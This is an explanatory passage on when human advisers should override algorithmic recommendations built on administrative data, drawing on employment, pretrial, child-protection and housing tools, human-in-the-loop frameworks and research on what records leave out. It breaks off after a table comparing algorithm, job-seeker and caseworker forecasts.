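# When Human Discretion Should Override Algorithmic Recommendations Built on Administrative Data

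## What are these recommendations, and who can override them?

Public agencies in many countries use statistical models to help decide who gets a place on a job programme, which reports of child abuse to investigate, who gets priority for scarce housing, and on what conditions to release a defendant before trial. The models use administrative data, which are records that an agency collects to run its services (such as benefit payments, past referrals and court dates) and later reuses to make predictions. The result usually reaches a frontline worker as a proposed action. This worker, here called an adviser, may be a caseworker, job counsellor, call screener or judge. In most of these systems, advisers can depart from what the model's output suggests, and people were debating when they should do so before these models existed.

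### From records to a recommendation

The steps are easiest to follow in a single system, and Sweden's is unusually well documented. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used the Swedish public employment service's internal documents and data, along with staff interviews, to reconstruct how it sorted newly unemployed people in 2022.

The designers fitted a model to the agency's files on people who had registered as unemployed in earlier years. Each file records the outcome, chiefly whether the person found full-time or part-time work within six months. Fitting the model meant searching for the formula that best links what the agency knew about each person at the start to that outcome. The formula takes 26 inputs. Job seekers supply some of them when they register online, such as age, education, country of birth and the occupation they want. Others come from the agency's registers,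 such as earlier registrations and programmes. The rest are local unemployment, median income, education levels and the share of foreign citizens in the person's postcode.

When a new person registers, the same formula turns her 26 inputs into a number. This is the risk score, a number for how likely a stated outcome is. (The Swedish outcome is a good one, finding work, so a high score means low risk. Many other tools run the opposite way.) The score adds two predicted probabilities, one for full-time work and one for part-time work:

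$$s = p_{\text{full}} + p_{\text{part}}$$

The sum ranks people from 0 to 1, but Rambjer warns against reading it as a probability in its own right.

To turn $s$ into a recommendation, the agency compares it with a cutoff $c(d)$ that depends on $d$, the number of days the person has been unemployed. If $s$ is above $c(d)$, the recommendation is "Independent Search", which means looking for work mostly on your own with digital self-service tools. If $s$ is below the cutoff, the recommendation is a programme, either job search assistance from a private contractor (coaching, CV writing, interview practice) or more intensive support such as vocational training or a language course.

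For most job seekers, the cutoff was 0.2 for the first 250 days of unemployment and then rose. On 8 September 2022, the agency moved the start of the rise from day 250 to day 180. Someone on day 200 with a score just above 0.2 could therefore get "Independent Search" in August and a programme in October, even with the same history and predicted chances.

The job seeker then speaks with an adviser by phone or video, within about two weeks of registering. The adviser sees the recommended category but not the score, asks 11 standard questions, and can correct the inputs and rerun the tool before making the assignment. Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, the employment service's page for job seekers, also says that the tool proposes a level of support and an employment officer decides.

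An override is an assignment that differs from the recommendation. The authority to make one is part of an adviser's discretion, the freedom to choose among permitted actions. In Sweden, the agency strongly advised its staff against departing from a recommendation of job search assistance, and advisers needed a committee's approval to give that assistance to someone for whom the tool had recommended something else. Advisers could decide on other overrides themselves.

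### Score, recommendation and decision

People often say "the algorithm decided", which confuses a recommendation with a decision. American pretrial release shows why the distinction matters. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools in the criminal courts. One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses nine factors, nearly all of them about the current charge and the person's past record with the courts, according to *How the PSA Works* by APPR, an initiative that supports courts in using the tool. The PSA produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, along with a flag for violent offences.

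Each jurisdiction has to turn those scores into recommendations by building a grid that matches every pair of scores to a presumptive level of release, from no conditions up to frequent check-ins or electronic monitoring. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, jail staff and others draw up the grid together, based partly on what monitoring the area can afford. Neighbouring counties can therefore attach different recommendations to identical scores. The grid does not cover detention, which depends on state and federal law, and is used only after a judge has decided to release someone.

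The grid can reflect policy aims that the scores do not. A person with no criminal history who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will score very low, but many jurisdictions add guidance that judges should consider stricter conditions anyway. A jurisdiction can accept the prediction and still want stricter conditions because of the charge itself.

*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) reports that the Flemish employment service has used its risk scores only to help staff choose whom to contact first. Advisers there can call people in a different order, but they aren't given a proposed programme that they could reject.

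An adviser who complains that "the tool got this one wrong" could mean that the risk score is inaccurate for this person, that the score is fine but the cutoff is badly placed, or that the person is at high risk but the proposed action would not help them.

### Children and housing in one American county

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs two of the best-known tools outside employment. One, in use since August 2016, shows call screeners a score when somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect. It draws on hundreds of data elements. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), it predicts whether the child will later be placed in foster care. Placement is a proxy label, meaning a recorded event that stands in for what the agency cares about,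 which is harm to the child.

The county investigates referrals flagged for "auto screen-in" by default, but the screener and supervisor can decline to open an investigation, so the process is less automatic than the name suggests. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the flag in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. They overrode it in the other 39%, which is a large share, but these figures measure only agreement and don't show whether the staff or the flag was right in those cases.

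Allegheny County's housing tool ranks households on the waiting list. It predicts four events over the next 12 months if a person stays homeless: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and another episode of homelessness. The tool combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and each vacancy goes to the eligible household with the highest score, so the cutoff depends on the number of empty units. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) also allows for human judgment. If the score does not fit what someone has told the intake staff, the staff can argue for a higher priority at a case conference, and a coordinator makes the final decision on referrals.

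In 2019, about 800 units became available for more than 2,000 assessed households. With so few units, moving one family up the list moves another down, and the adviser has probably never met that other family.

In all these examples, there is no decision until a person acts. Other systems decide by default, but a person can step in, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) calls "human on the loop."

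### Why an adviser stays in charge

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), the classic account of the adviser's job, predates these tools by decades. It uses the term for schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky's main claim is that these workers make policy as well as carry it out. A legislature can require that help go to those who need it, but what the public gets is the sum of thousands of small decisions made in crowded offices. He thought much of this discretion was unavoidable because teaching, nursing, policing and judging require responding to each individual, and he doubted that society was ready to hand such decisions to "machines and programmed formats".

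Later writers added that frontline workers know local conditions that a central rule can't account for. The literature that *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats* reviews also includes a democratic argument for discretion, which is that the people most affected by a decision can make their case to someone who can act on it.

Designers of the new tools have mostly accepted some role for human discretion. *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) lists their reasons in children's services: the work is sensitive, the data are incomplete, the models may have their own biases, and the law in some places restricts fully automated decisions. Another reason is that most studies showing that algorithms predict better than people compare the algorithm alone with the person alone, so they don't show how well the two would do together.

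### Why agencies wanted scores in the first place

Lipsky's book also supplies much of the case against discretion. Advisers are supposed to respond to individuals, but heavy caseloads force them to process people in bulk. They may find fair shortcuts, but at worst, Lipsky wrote, they give in to favouritism and stereotyping. Two people in the same circumstances can then get different answers from the same office because they saw different advisers.

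A formula gives the same output for the same inputs, and it tends to predict better than a person does. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, trace the evidence back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954. Since then, researchers have found that statistical models, and even simple rules, predict academic success, job performance and psychiatric prognosis better than human judges do. The studies Kern and colleagues cite also find that models predict long-term unemployment, usually defined as more than a year without work, much better than people do. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, the Swedish government ordered its tool in 2019 because it wanted more consistent and more accurate assessments.

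A score has to be compared with the method it replaces. When Kern and colleagues wrote, Germany still relied mainly on advisers' own estimates of how soon a person would find work. Other agencies use fixed rules, such as a minimum time unemployed. Allegheny County's earlier housing assessment asked people in the middle of a crisis about self-harm, drug use and risky sex, and depended on their memory and willingness to answer. Concerns that the new score uses records that are sparse for some people and sometimes wrong have to be weighed against those problems with the earlier assessment.

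Still, the models are not especially accurate in absolute terms. Kern and colleagues report accuracy between 60% and 86% for job-seeker tools around the world. The Swedish agency reported 68% for its own model, compared with 57% for random classification, and replaced it in April 2023 because of poor performance. Consistency also has a drawback, because a formula fitted to data from a labour market that treated women or immigrants worse will reproduce that pattern every time.

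Expertise and bias are hard to separate, even within one practitioner. Snow interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in the UK and the US, and nine described weighing a tool's output against their own judgment, as its designers hope they will. Seven of those nine also showed signs of bias when Snow gave them test cases. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, but the practitioners also heard that an almost identical case had been closed the week before even though the child was being abused. Several said this would make them more cautious about the boy. Snow thinks a vivid memory was overriding their judgment, but accepts that some of the added caution could be reasonable learning from new evidence. The sample is tiny, and five of the 13 were not yet using the tool in practice, so the proportions mean little, but the difficulty of telling bias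 from reasonable learning seems real.

### The carer

In an invented example, Marta is 44 and has just lost her job as a bookkeeper. Her employment service uses a tool much like the Swedish one. She has a vocational qualification, nineteen years of nearly unbroken work and a postcode with low unemployment. Her score is 0.6 against a cutoff of 0.2, so the recommendation is Independent Search. At the interview she mentions that her father had a stroke three weeks ago and that she has become his full-time carer. No register holds this yet, so it is private information, meaning information about the case that the adviser has and the tool lacks. The adviser overrides the recommendation and puts Marta on a programme.

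The adviser's decision may have been a good one because it used information the model lacked. Bookkeepers with Marta's record usually find work within six months, but those who spend all day looking after a parent often don't. If the model's inputs had included her caregiving, it might have placed her below the cutoff.

The adviser may instead be serving a different aim. A score that predicts who will struggle to find work doesn't predict whom a programme would help. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) describe frontline workers whose official policy often requires them to put the most vulnerable first, while their managers judge them on results, which favours whoever would benefit most. A few hours of flexible coaching might keep Marta in touch with her profession, but a full-time course she can't attend would waste a place.

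The third possibility is that the adviser's judgment is biased. The adviser may be giving far too much weight to one of last year's clients, a carer who never got back to work. Or the adviser may be favouring Marta because she is easy to sympathise with, and will give Independent Search to the next carer, who is curt and arrives late.

Rambjer likewise asks whether real advisers' departures from the tool bring in private information, reflect a trade-off between competing goals, or merely reintroduce bias and noise. The agency's files may not help much in answering this. Swedish advisers had to enter a reason when they moved someone out of job search assistance, but the data Rambjer worked with contain no reason for an override like Marta's, from Independent Search into a programme.

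## What kinds of human-in-the-loop arrangement are there?

Marta's adviser found out about her father because the employment service requires an interview before it assigns anyone. People also use "human in the loop" for systems without such an interview. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, it was a person who had to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning it was someone whose responses helped train a model.

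Researchers have classified human-in-the-loop arrangements by who controls the training, whether a decision can take effect without the person, which cases reach the person, and what the person is there to do. A call screener in Pittsburgh could work under any of these arrangements, so calling hers "human-in-the-loop" doesn't establish whether her knowledge of a family can affect what happens to them.

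### Who controls the training

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts the arrangements for building a model by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the program keeps control. It selects examples, often those with the least certain predictions, and a person labels them. In interactive machine learning, the person and the program work more closely together, with the person correcting the model's output and seeing the effect straight away. In machine teaching, a subject expert controls what the program learns from.

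Suppose a county wants its experienced screeners to mark which old child-protection referrals deserved an investigation. With active learning, the program might pick 300 borderline referrals and show them to the screeners one at a time. With interactive machine learning, a screener might notice that the model gives oddly low scores to reports from schools, correct a few, and see how the other scores change. With machine teaching, she would choose the cases herself, perhaps starting with clear neglect and then adding families whose only problem is poverty.

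In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe model updates in interactive machine learning as rapid (they happen at once), focused (they change one aspect of the model) and incremental (each change is small). They also report an experiment by Cakmak and others in which people taught a robot by answering its questions. The robot learned faster this way, but participants found the constant stream of questions annoying, and some said they had begun to "turn their brain off". Caseworkers with a full day of other work might well react the same way.

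*A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* (Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2021) covers four questions: why humans should be in the loop, where in the process they take part, who they are, and how they interact with the model. The reasons it reports from the literature are that some tasks are too complicated for a model alone, that models are hard to interpret, and that people find some results unsatisfactory. People can help prepare the data, build the model, and evaluate and refine the result.

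In one example, researchers trained neural networks on a huge database of water-meter readings, which are much like an agency's records, and got poor predictions. Standard data cleaning helped, but the predictions became very accurate only after experts also helped define which readings the networks should learn from.

The people in the loop range from anonymous online workers to specialists, and the review generally favours specialists, although they cost more. *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* classifies how people take part by the number of interactions. A person may step in once, a set number of times, or until satisfied with the output.

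People who help train the model can add general knowledge. A job counsellor could tell the designers that new caring duties keep people out of work, and the agency could start recording those duties. But she couldn't have told the designers about Marta's father's stroke, because it happened after the agency fitted its model. Private information about a specific case has to come in later, when the agency is using the tool.

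### Whether a decision can happen without the person

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux propose a causal test for that later stage, which engineers call run time. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this person constitutive and compare her to a gate. A person who can change a decision but isn't needed for it is on the loop. They call this person corrective and compare her to a switch.

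The easiest way to apply the test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. An adviser is a gate if her cases wait for her when she is out sick, and at most a switch if the assignments go out anyway.

Anyone whose signature is required is a gate, even if signing has become routine. An adviser who approves 200 assignments in an afternoon without reading them is still in the loop, because none of them could have taken effect without her. Baum and Laux accept this, but they treat effective oversight as a separate matter that depends on whether the person is prepared and able to intervene. They think a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a gate who approves everything. The law has its own requirements, discussed later.

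An older way of sorting these systems ranks them by how much authority the machine has. The best-known version is a ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used in 2000. At level 5, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The scale treats the step from 5 to 6 as one more increment, like the step from 4 to 5. Baum and Laux point out that this step changes the human's causal role from gate to switch, since the action no longer needs approval and goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time.

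That difference matters most in an overloaded office. Job seekers wait if advisers must approve each case and fall behind, but if advisers can only veto, the recommendations take effect unread, including the ones an adviser would have stopped. Baum and Laux present their distinction as an addition to the scale, which captures things the causal test leaves out, such as how many options the computer offers.

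They also separate corrective involvement by its timing:

- Synchronous involvement means that the person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. A supervisor who checks a batch of assignments every Friday, before the letters go out, is still synchronous, because the delay makes no difference to what she can stop.
- Asynchronous involvement means that the person reviews decisions after they have taken effect and changes how the system handles later ones. An audit in June might show that the tool does badly with carers, and the agency could then adjust it.
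- Anticipatory involvement means setting limits in advance and revising them in the light of experience, for example with a rule that no one who reports a new caring duty goes to Independent Search automatically.

Only synchronous involvement would have let someone change Marta's assignment based on what she told them. The audit would have come too late for her. The advance rule would have helped if whoever wrote it had considered carers and the system could identify her as one.

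Baum and Laux also classify arrangements by whether the person's judgment is independent of the machine. In a complementary arrangement, the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means. Their example is a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning and her impressions of the case. In a hybrid arrangement, the judgment could not have had the same content without the machine, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. Gates and switches can each be complementary or hybrid, which gives four combinations.

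The boundary is a matter of degree. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who can override a warning system, but whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to follow its predictions. She still disagrees with it sometimes, though less independently than she may think. A job counsellor could drift in the same direction after five years of seeing "Independent Search" beside bookkeepers' names. The words "in principle" also make the test for a complementary arrangement rather easy to pass. A counsellor could always have interviewed Marta without looking at the recommendation, but that doesn't show that she formed her view that way. An agency that wants its advisers to serve as a check would need to know how they form their views in practice.

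### Which cases reach the person

An agency may not have enough staff to look closely at every case. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, survey ways of dividing the work. Under human oversight, the model makes a prediction for each case, and a person accepts or rejects it. Under learning to abstain, the model handles some cases and a person handles the others, with no exchange between them. (The survey also covers systems in which person and model repeatedly correct each other before they settle on an answer.)

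In learning to reject, the older form of abstaining, the model declines a case when it is likely to be wrong, either because the case looks unlike its training data or because two answers seem about equally probable. Declining has to carry a penalty, or the model could avoid every error by declining every case. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and a fixed amount $R$ for each declined case. If $R$ is 0.2, the model should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%.

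This takes no account of how well the person would do with the declined case. Learning to defer does, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it. Let $x$ be the recorded information about a case, $L_M$ the loss if the model decides and $L_H$ the loss if the human decides, which can include the cost of the human's time. A deferral policy $\rho(x)$ equals 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if it stays with the model. The loss for the case is then

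$$L = (1-\rho(x))\,L_M + \rho(x)\,L_H$$

Only one of the two terms counts in any given case. To make the expected loss as small as possible, the system should therefore send the case to the human when

$$\mathbb{E}[L_H \mid x] < \mathbb{E}[L_M \mid x]$$

The human gets the case when the human's expected loss is lower than the model's. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends this rule to several experts by considering only the one with the lowest expected loss. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that when all errors are equally serious and time adds no loss, the model keeps the case if its best answer is at least as likely to be correct as the best expert's.

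The rule gives each case to whichever of the model or the adviser is more likely to be right, however hard the case is. A model that is right 60% of the time should keep a case if the adviser would be right only 55% of the time, but a model that is right 95% of the time should hand one over to an adviser who would be right 98% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extend this idea by training the model around a particular expert, so that it can concentrate on cases where that expert is weak. They expect this to help most when data are scarce or the model is simple.

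All of this depends on knowing how accurate advisers are on the cases sent to them. Suppose that a fifth of job seekers have thin files, perhaps because they moved to the country recently. The model predicts correctly for 60% of them and for 85% of everyone else. The agency knows only that its advisers are right 70% of the time overall, so sending the thin files to advisers looks like it would raise accuracy on those cases by ten percentage points.

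An overall accuracy of 70% is equally consistent with advisers being right about 90% of people with thin files and 65% of the rest, or about 50% and 75%. Deferring to advisers on the thin files would raise accuracy on those cases by 30 percentage points in the first scenario and lower it by 10 in the second. The agency can't tell which applies without knowing how advisers do on those cases. If it assumes that advisers are equally accurate for everyone, it has gone back to learning to reject, and Punzi and colleagues warn that a person may struggle with the same cases that the model found difficult.

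To estimate advisers' accuracy, the designers need a record of what advisers predicted in cases where the true outcome is known, but agencies mostly record decisions. Putting Marta on a course isn't a prediction that she would otherwise stay unemployed, and the course may change what happens to her. If advisers had already seen the tool's output, the record would reflect the accuracy of the adviser and tool together. Some of the methods that Punzi and colleagues review also assume that the people who made the old decisions will receive the new cases, but staff change jobs.

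There is a further problem even when the agency has good estimates, and the survey's notation makes it easy to see. Write $z$ for information that only the human has. An overseer's choice to accept or reject a prediction $\hat{y}$ is a function of the recorded data, the prediction and the private information:

$$\rho_H(x, \hat{y}, z) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

The deferral policy $\rho(x)$ depends on $x$ alone. It can reflect that advisers tend to know useful things about people with a certain kind of file, but not what an adviser would learn about this particular person. The model probably does well with steady work histories like Marta's, so a deferral system would probably leave her case to the model, and nobody would ask about her father. An adviser who interviews everyone could find out about him. But the adviser could also wrongly overrule the model in all the other bookkeepers'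 cases, a risk that deferral avoids.

### What the person is there to do

In the arrangements described so far, the human's purpose is to improve decisions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often add a person without saying what that person should achieve. They identify nine possible roles, and one person may fill several.

The corrective role is closest to the case for overrides. One form of it is catching plain errors, and Michigan's unemployment agency learned the need for this after it automated its fraud checks. Its MIDAS system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. An audit found an error rate of 93%. Human review didn't guarantee a correct decision, since 44% of the fraud findings that involved a reviewer were also wrong.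 The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure exactly how much reviewers helped.

A person may also correct for a systematic bias in the model, or adjust a generally sound recommendation to circumstances it doesn't reflect. Crootof and colleagues call the second of these situational correction. In their example, a medical risk calculator assumes that blood transfusions will be available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses them. The doctor knows why the calculator is wrong about this patient, even if it is right about patients in general. Marta's adviser made the same kind of correction.

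But they warn that advisers shouldn't overturn every recommendation just because each person's circumstances differ in some way. If advisers tailor recommendations by default, the agency loses the consistency and efficiency it wanted from the tool, as well as accuracy when advisers make mistakes.

Several other roles have more to do with how the decision affects the person it is about. A human can give reasons, which helps that person accept the decision or work out how to contest it. In a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them. Some writers hold that letting a machine settle something important about a person's life is an affront to dignity. Others think dignity depends on what the human does, such as listening to the person's account. A human can also act as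 an interface, helping people use the system, as Swedish advisers do when they correct a job seeker's inputs.

The remaining roles mostly serve the institution, the staff or the stability of the system. A human may take over when the system breaks down, or deliberately slow it down. Someone may be there to take responsibility, which is fair if she had the power and time to decide well, but not if she is there to take the blame for a tool she couldn't control. Humans may also be kept in the loop to protect their jobs, or to show that somebody has done something about the risks. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for show.

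These purposes can conflict. A counsellor who follows every recommendation adds nothing to accuracy, but she may still explain decisions well and treat people with respect. If the agency keeps her for those reasons, her override record is a poor measure of her work. If it keeps her because she is supposed to know things that the records lack, it should look for evidence that her overrides improve outcomes. Crootof and colleagues also warn against listing what humans and machines each do better and then adding a human to supply whatever the machine lacks. Working with a tool changes how people behave, so the combination may have weaknesses that neither had alone.

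### Three arrangements in practice

The table applies these distinctions to the Swedish employment service and to Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, which uses one score in two different ways.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Causal role | How private information can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job counsellor must sign each assignment (Sweden) | Nobody gets an assignment | Gate | In the interview, followed by a corrected input or an override |
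| A screening team has a score that it may use or ignore (Allegheny referrals without the automatic flag) | The team reaches no decision | Gate | In the call and the team's discussion |
| A default action takes effect unless a supervisor overrides it (Allegheny referrals with the flag) | The default stands and an investigation follows | Synchronous switch | Through whatever the supervisor learns before the investigation opens |

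The classification depends on where you draw the boundary of the process. In Allegheny County, someone has to take the call before there is a score, so a person is a gate for the hotline as a whole. In the narrower decision about whether to investigate a flagged referral, the supervisor is closer to a switch. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car that needs its driver's consent to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects.

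The screening team with an optional score has the most room to use what it knows, because it has to make a decision anyway and has no proposed action to override. But an evaluator will find it harder to tell when private information changed the outcome, because there is no recommendation to compare the decision with.

The Swedish counsellor also has to act, and she speaks to every job seeker. If the missing fact belongs in one of the tool's 26 inputs, as when a qualification is out of date, she can correct the input and get a new recommendation. The tool has no input for a new caring duty, so she can take that into account only by overriding the recommendation. A gate without an interview would be much less useful here, because a manager who signs the same assignments from the file sees roughly the data the model used and would not know about the stroke.

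With the default action, private information changes the outcome only if it reaches the supervisor in time and is strong enough to make her intervene. If the call screener heard something reassuring but forgot to pass it on, the investigation goes ahead. The county may want this, since missing a case of abuse can be far worse than making an unnecessary visit. The default doesn't apply to low scores, so when a referral scores low but the caller sounded frightened, the county relies on the screener's discretion.

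Some arrangements combine a gate with a second check, such as the committee that must approve certain overrides in Sweden. The committee can stop a careless override, but it hears about the job seeker second-hand, so facts the adviser can document will probably count for more than an impression she formed during a phone call.

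## What do administrative records leave out?

Marta's adviser could support her override with a hospital letter about the stroke, but much of what advisers learn is harder to document. Some of it has no field on any form. Some reaches the file late or distorted, and some advisers leave out on purpose. Designers can also train a tool to predict the wrong outcome, and then even a complete file wouldn't correct the recommendation. An agency can fix some of these problems by collecting more data, but for others it has to rely on an adviser who can override the tool.

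### Facts with no place on the form

Agencies mostly record what they need to pay benefits, schedule hearings and account for spending. Few payments depend on whether a grandmother takes the children at weekends, or whether a job seeker has become discouraged after forty rejections, so staff have little reason to record such details.

Even a long form can leave things out. Saxena and Guha (2023) observed 80 team meetings at an agency in Wisconsin over two years and interviewed 20 of its staff for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. Caseworkers there assess each foster child with the 104-item Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) form. An algorithm turns the answers into recommended mental health services, a level of foster care and a payment rate for the foster parents.

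The CANS assessment covers a child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One consultant said that behaviour often depends on what or who triggers it, and that CANS has no place to record this. If a child became aggressive when a parent's new partner moved in, the score would reflect the aggression but not the partner. Another consultant described a child who has a severe crisis every year around the holidays, when a foster parent has to give up work to provide full-time care. Staff expect the crisis, but an assessment done in September would miss it.

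A therapist at the agency pointed out that children often behave worse when they start therapy because they are beginning to face what happened to them. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the therapy was failing and stop it.

### What Danish caseworkers won't write down

In *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) studied a large job centre near Copenhagen that wanted to predict long-term unemployment. They spent four weeks there over seven months, observing and interviewing seven caseworkers and sitting in on meetings with job seekers.

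Danish law gave these caseworkers two main categories for people on cash benefits. People in group 2.2 were "ready to work", meaning they could take a full-time job within three months. They had to apply for at least two jobs a week or risk losing payments. People in group 2.3 had problems beyond unemployment and received training or other activities first. Many job seekers fitted neither group, so the caseworkers had added their own finer categories. A "light" 2.2 could work, while a "heavy" 2.2 might have been on benefits for years or smell of alcohol. A "coming" 2.3 was waiting for the paperwork, and the "best" 2.3s were almost ready for a job.

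The informal labels affected how caseworkers treated clients. One caseworker invited only the "best 2.3s" to a course on job skills. Another let a "heavy" client, whom the researchers call Lene, send two applications instead of four in two weeks. The law didn't allow this, but the caseworker thought a sanction would push Lene over the edge.

Caseworkers kept the labels out of the file for several reasons. Job seekers have a right to read their files, and the caseworkers didn't want any of them to find out they had been labeled "heavy". They also worried that a label would stay with someone who had changed. One caseworker had taken over a client whom a colleague called aggressive, and found that he wasn't. They expected outsiders to misread words that made sense among colleagues. It also suited them that a prediction tool would lack the information it needed.

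Computer scientists on the same project ran into this gap when they tried to train models on the centre's records. The most common reasons recorded for leaving a category were "other" and "change to other match group". The developers wanted to know, among other things, whether a case had ended with a job, but these entries were little help.

The study shows that caseworkers use information missing from the records, but not that this information is accurate. Nobody checked whether "heavy" clients stayed unemployed longer than "light" ones with similar files. Some labels, such as "the lazy" and "the psychopaths", are judgments of character, and caseworkers often adopted them from colleagues. The case of the supposedly aggressive man illustrates the danger of writing such labels down, but his had spread by word of mouth anyway, and he couldn't dispute a label that wasn't in his file.

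### Late and wrong entries

The Danish caseworkers also struggled with the formal categories. To put someone in group 2.3, they needed documents, usually medical records, which could arrive too late. Some people refused to be examined or missed the appointment. One caseworker had a client who hadn't worked for eight years but was still officially classed as able to start a job within three months. The caseworker suspected the category was wrong but couldn't change it without the paperwork. The government also wanted to move 20,700 people from group 2.3 to group 2.2, so a change of category might reflect that target rather than a change in the person's health.

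Much of what is in a file comes from people the adviser has never met. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) cites research that found Danish job-placement workers had to piece cases together from more than 20 IT systems. These workers depend on notes from colleagues, doctors and other departments, and one late or careless entry can affect everyone who later uses the file.

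In Wisconsin, some of the wrong entries were deliberate. The CANS answers determine what foster parents are paid, and good foster homes are scarce, so caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to keep placements going. Some foster parents pressed for the rate they had received for a previous child. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no room, staff changed the scores to match a home that was available. They also raised scores before the holidays for a child who had a crisis at that time each year.

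Saxena and Guha call much of this "repair work", since the caseworkers were trying to make the algorithm work for the children. But the data no longer reflect the children's needs, and any model trained on the data will learn from the adjusted scores. These edits are effectively overrides, so an agency that counted only open departures from the recommendation would greatly overestimate how often its staff agreed with the tool.

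### Thin files and thick files

The length of someone's file depends on how much contact they have had with the agencies that supply the data. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) uses German employment records that include a job only if it is subject to social security contributions, so ten years of successful self-employment could look like a long gap. Public mental health data record a family that uses a public clinic but may omit one that pays for a private therapist.

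Extensive records also cause problems. Saxena and Guha cite an analysis by Gerchick and colleagues, which found that the inputs to Allegheny County's child-protection tool include fixed markers of past involvement with the criminal courts or public benefits. A parent can't remove an old jail booking by doing well afterward. The tool's designers also combined risk scores across each household, so one member's history could make a whole family "risky by association".

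Past contact may still be a good predictor, and an adviser shouldn't ignore six earlier referrals just because the family is poor. But comparing families is difficult because a low score can mean either that a family has few problems or that the county has few records of them. An adviser who knows which is true has a reason to read the score differently.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

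Administrative records can also leave out the outcome of interest, so that a tool has to predict a proxy instead. The Allegheny tool predicts foster placement, which happens only if somebody reports the family, the county investigates, and the authorities decide to remove the child. A child who is abused at home but never removed is therefore recorded in the training data as a good outcome, and a child removed without good reason as a bad one.

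The best-known example comes from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The tool predicted costs reasonably well for both groups, but it was a mistake to treat cost as a measure of illness.

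When a tool uses foster care placement as a proxy for harm, its score may correctly indicate that a child is unlikely to be placed, while the screener correctly believes that the child is being hurt. Adding more data would improve the prediction of placement but wouldn't settle that disagreement, and it could make matters worse if it gave staff more confidence in the score.

### Do people know more than the records?

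Measuring the value of the missing information requires forecasts for the same people from a model that has only their records and from someone who knows them. Van den Berg and colleagues had both kinds of forecast for 1,158 people in five German regions who became unemployed between August 2012 and January 2013. The forecasts predicted whether each person would find a job within six months.

The job seekers estimated their own chances of finding a job, as a percentage, in a telephone survey four to six weeks after becoming unemployed. Their caseworkers had already judged whether they would find work within six months, usually after a first meeting of about 50 minutes. The third forecast came from a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on people from the same regions who had become unemployed a year earlier, using their education,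 personal characteristics and up to seven years of work history. They counted any probability above 50% as a prediction that the person would find a job.

| Source of the forecast | Share predicted to find a job | Correct forecasts | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 67% | 64.7% | 0.084 |
| Job seeker | almost 80% | 63.0% | 0.076 |
| Caseworker | 53% | 59.7% | 0.036 |

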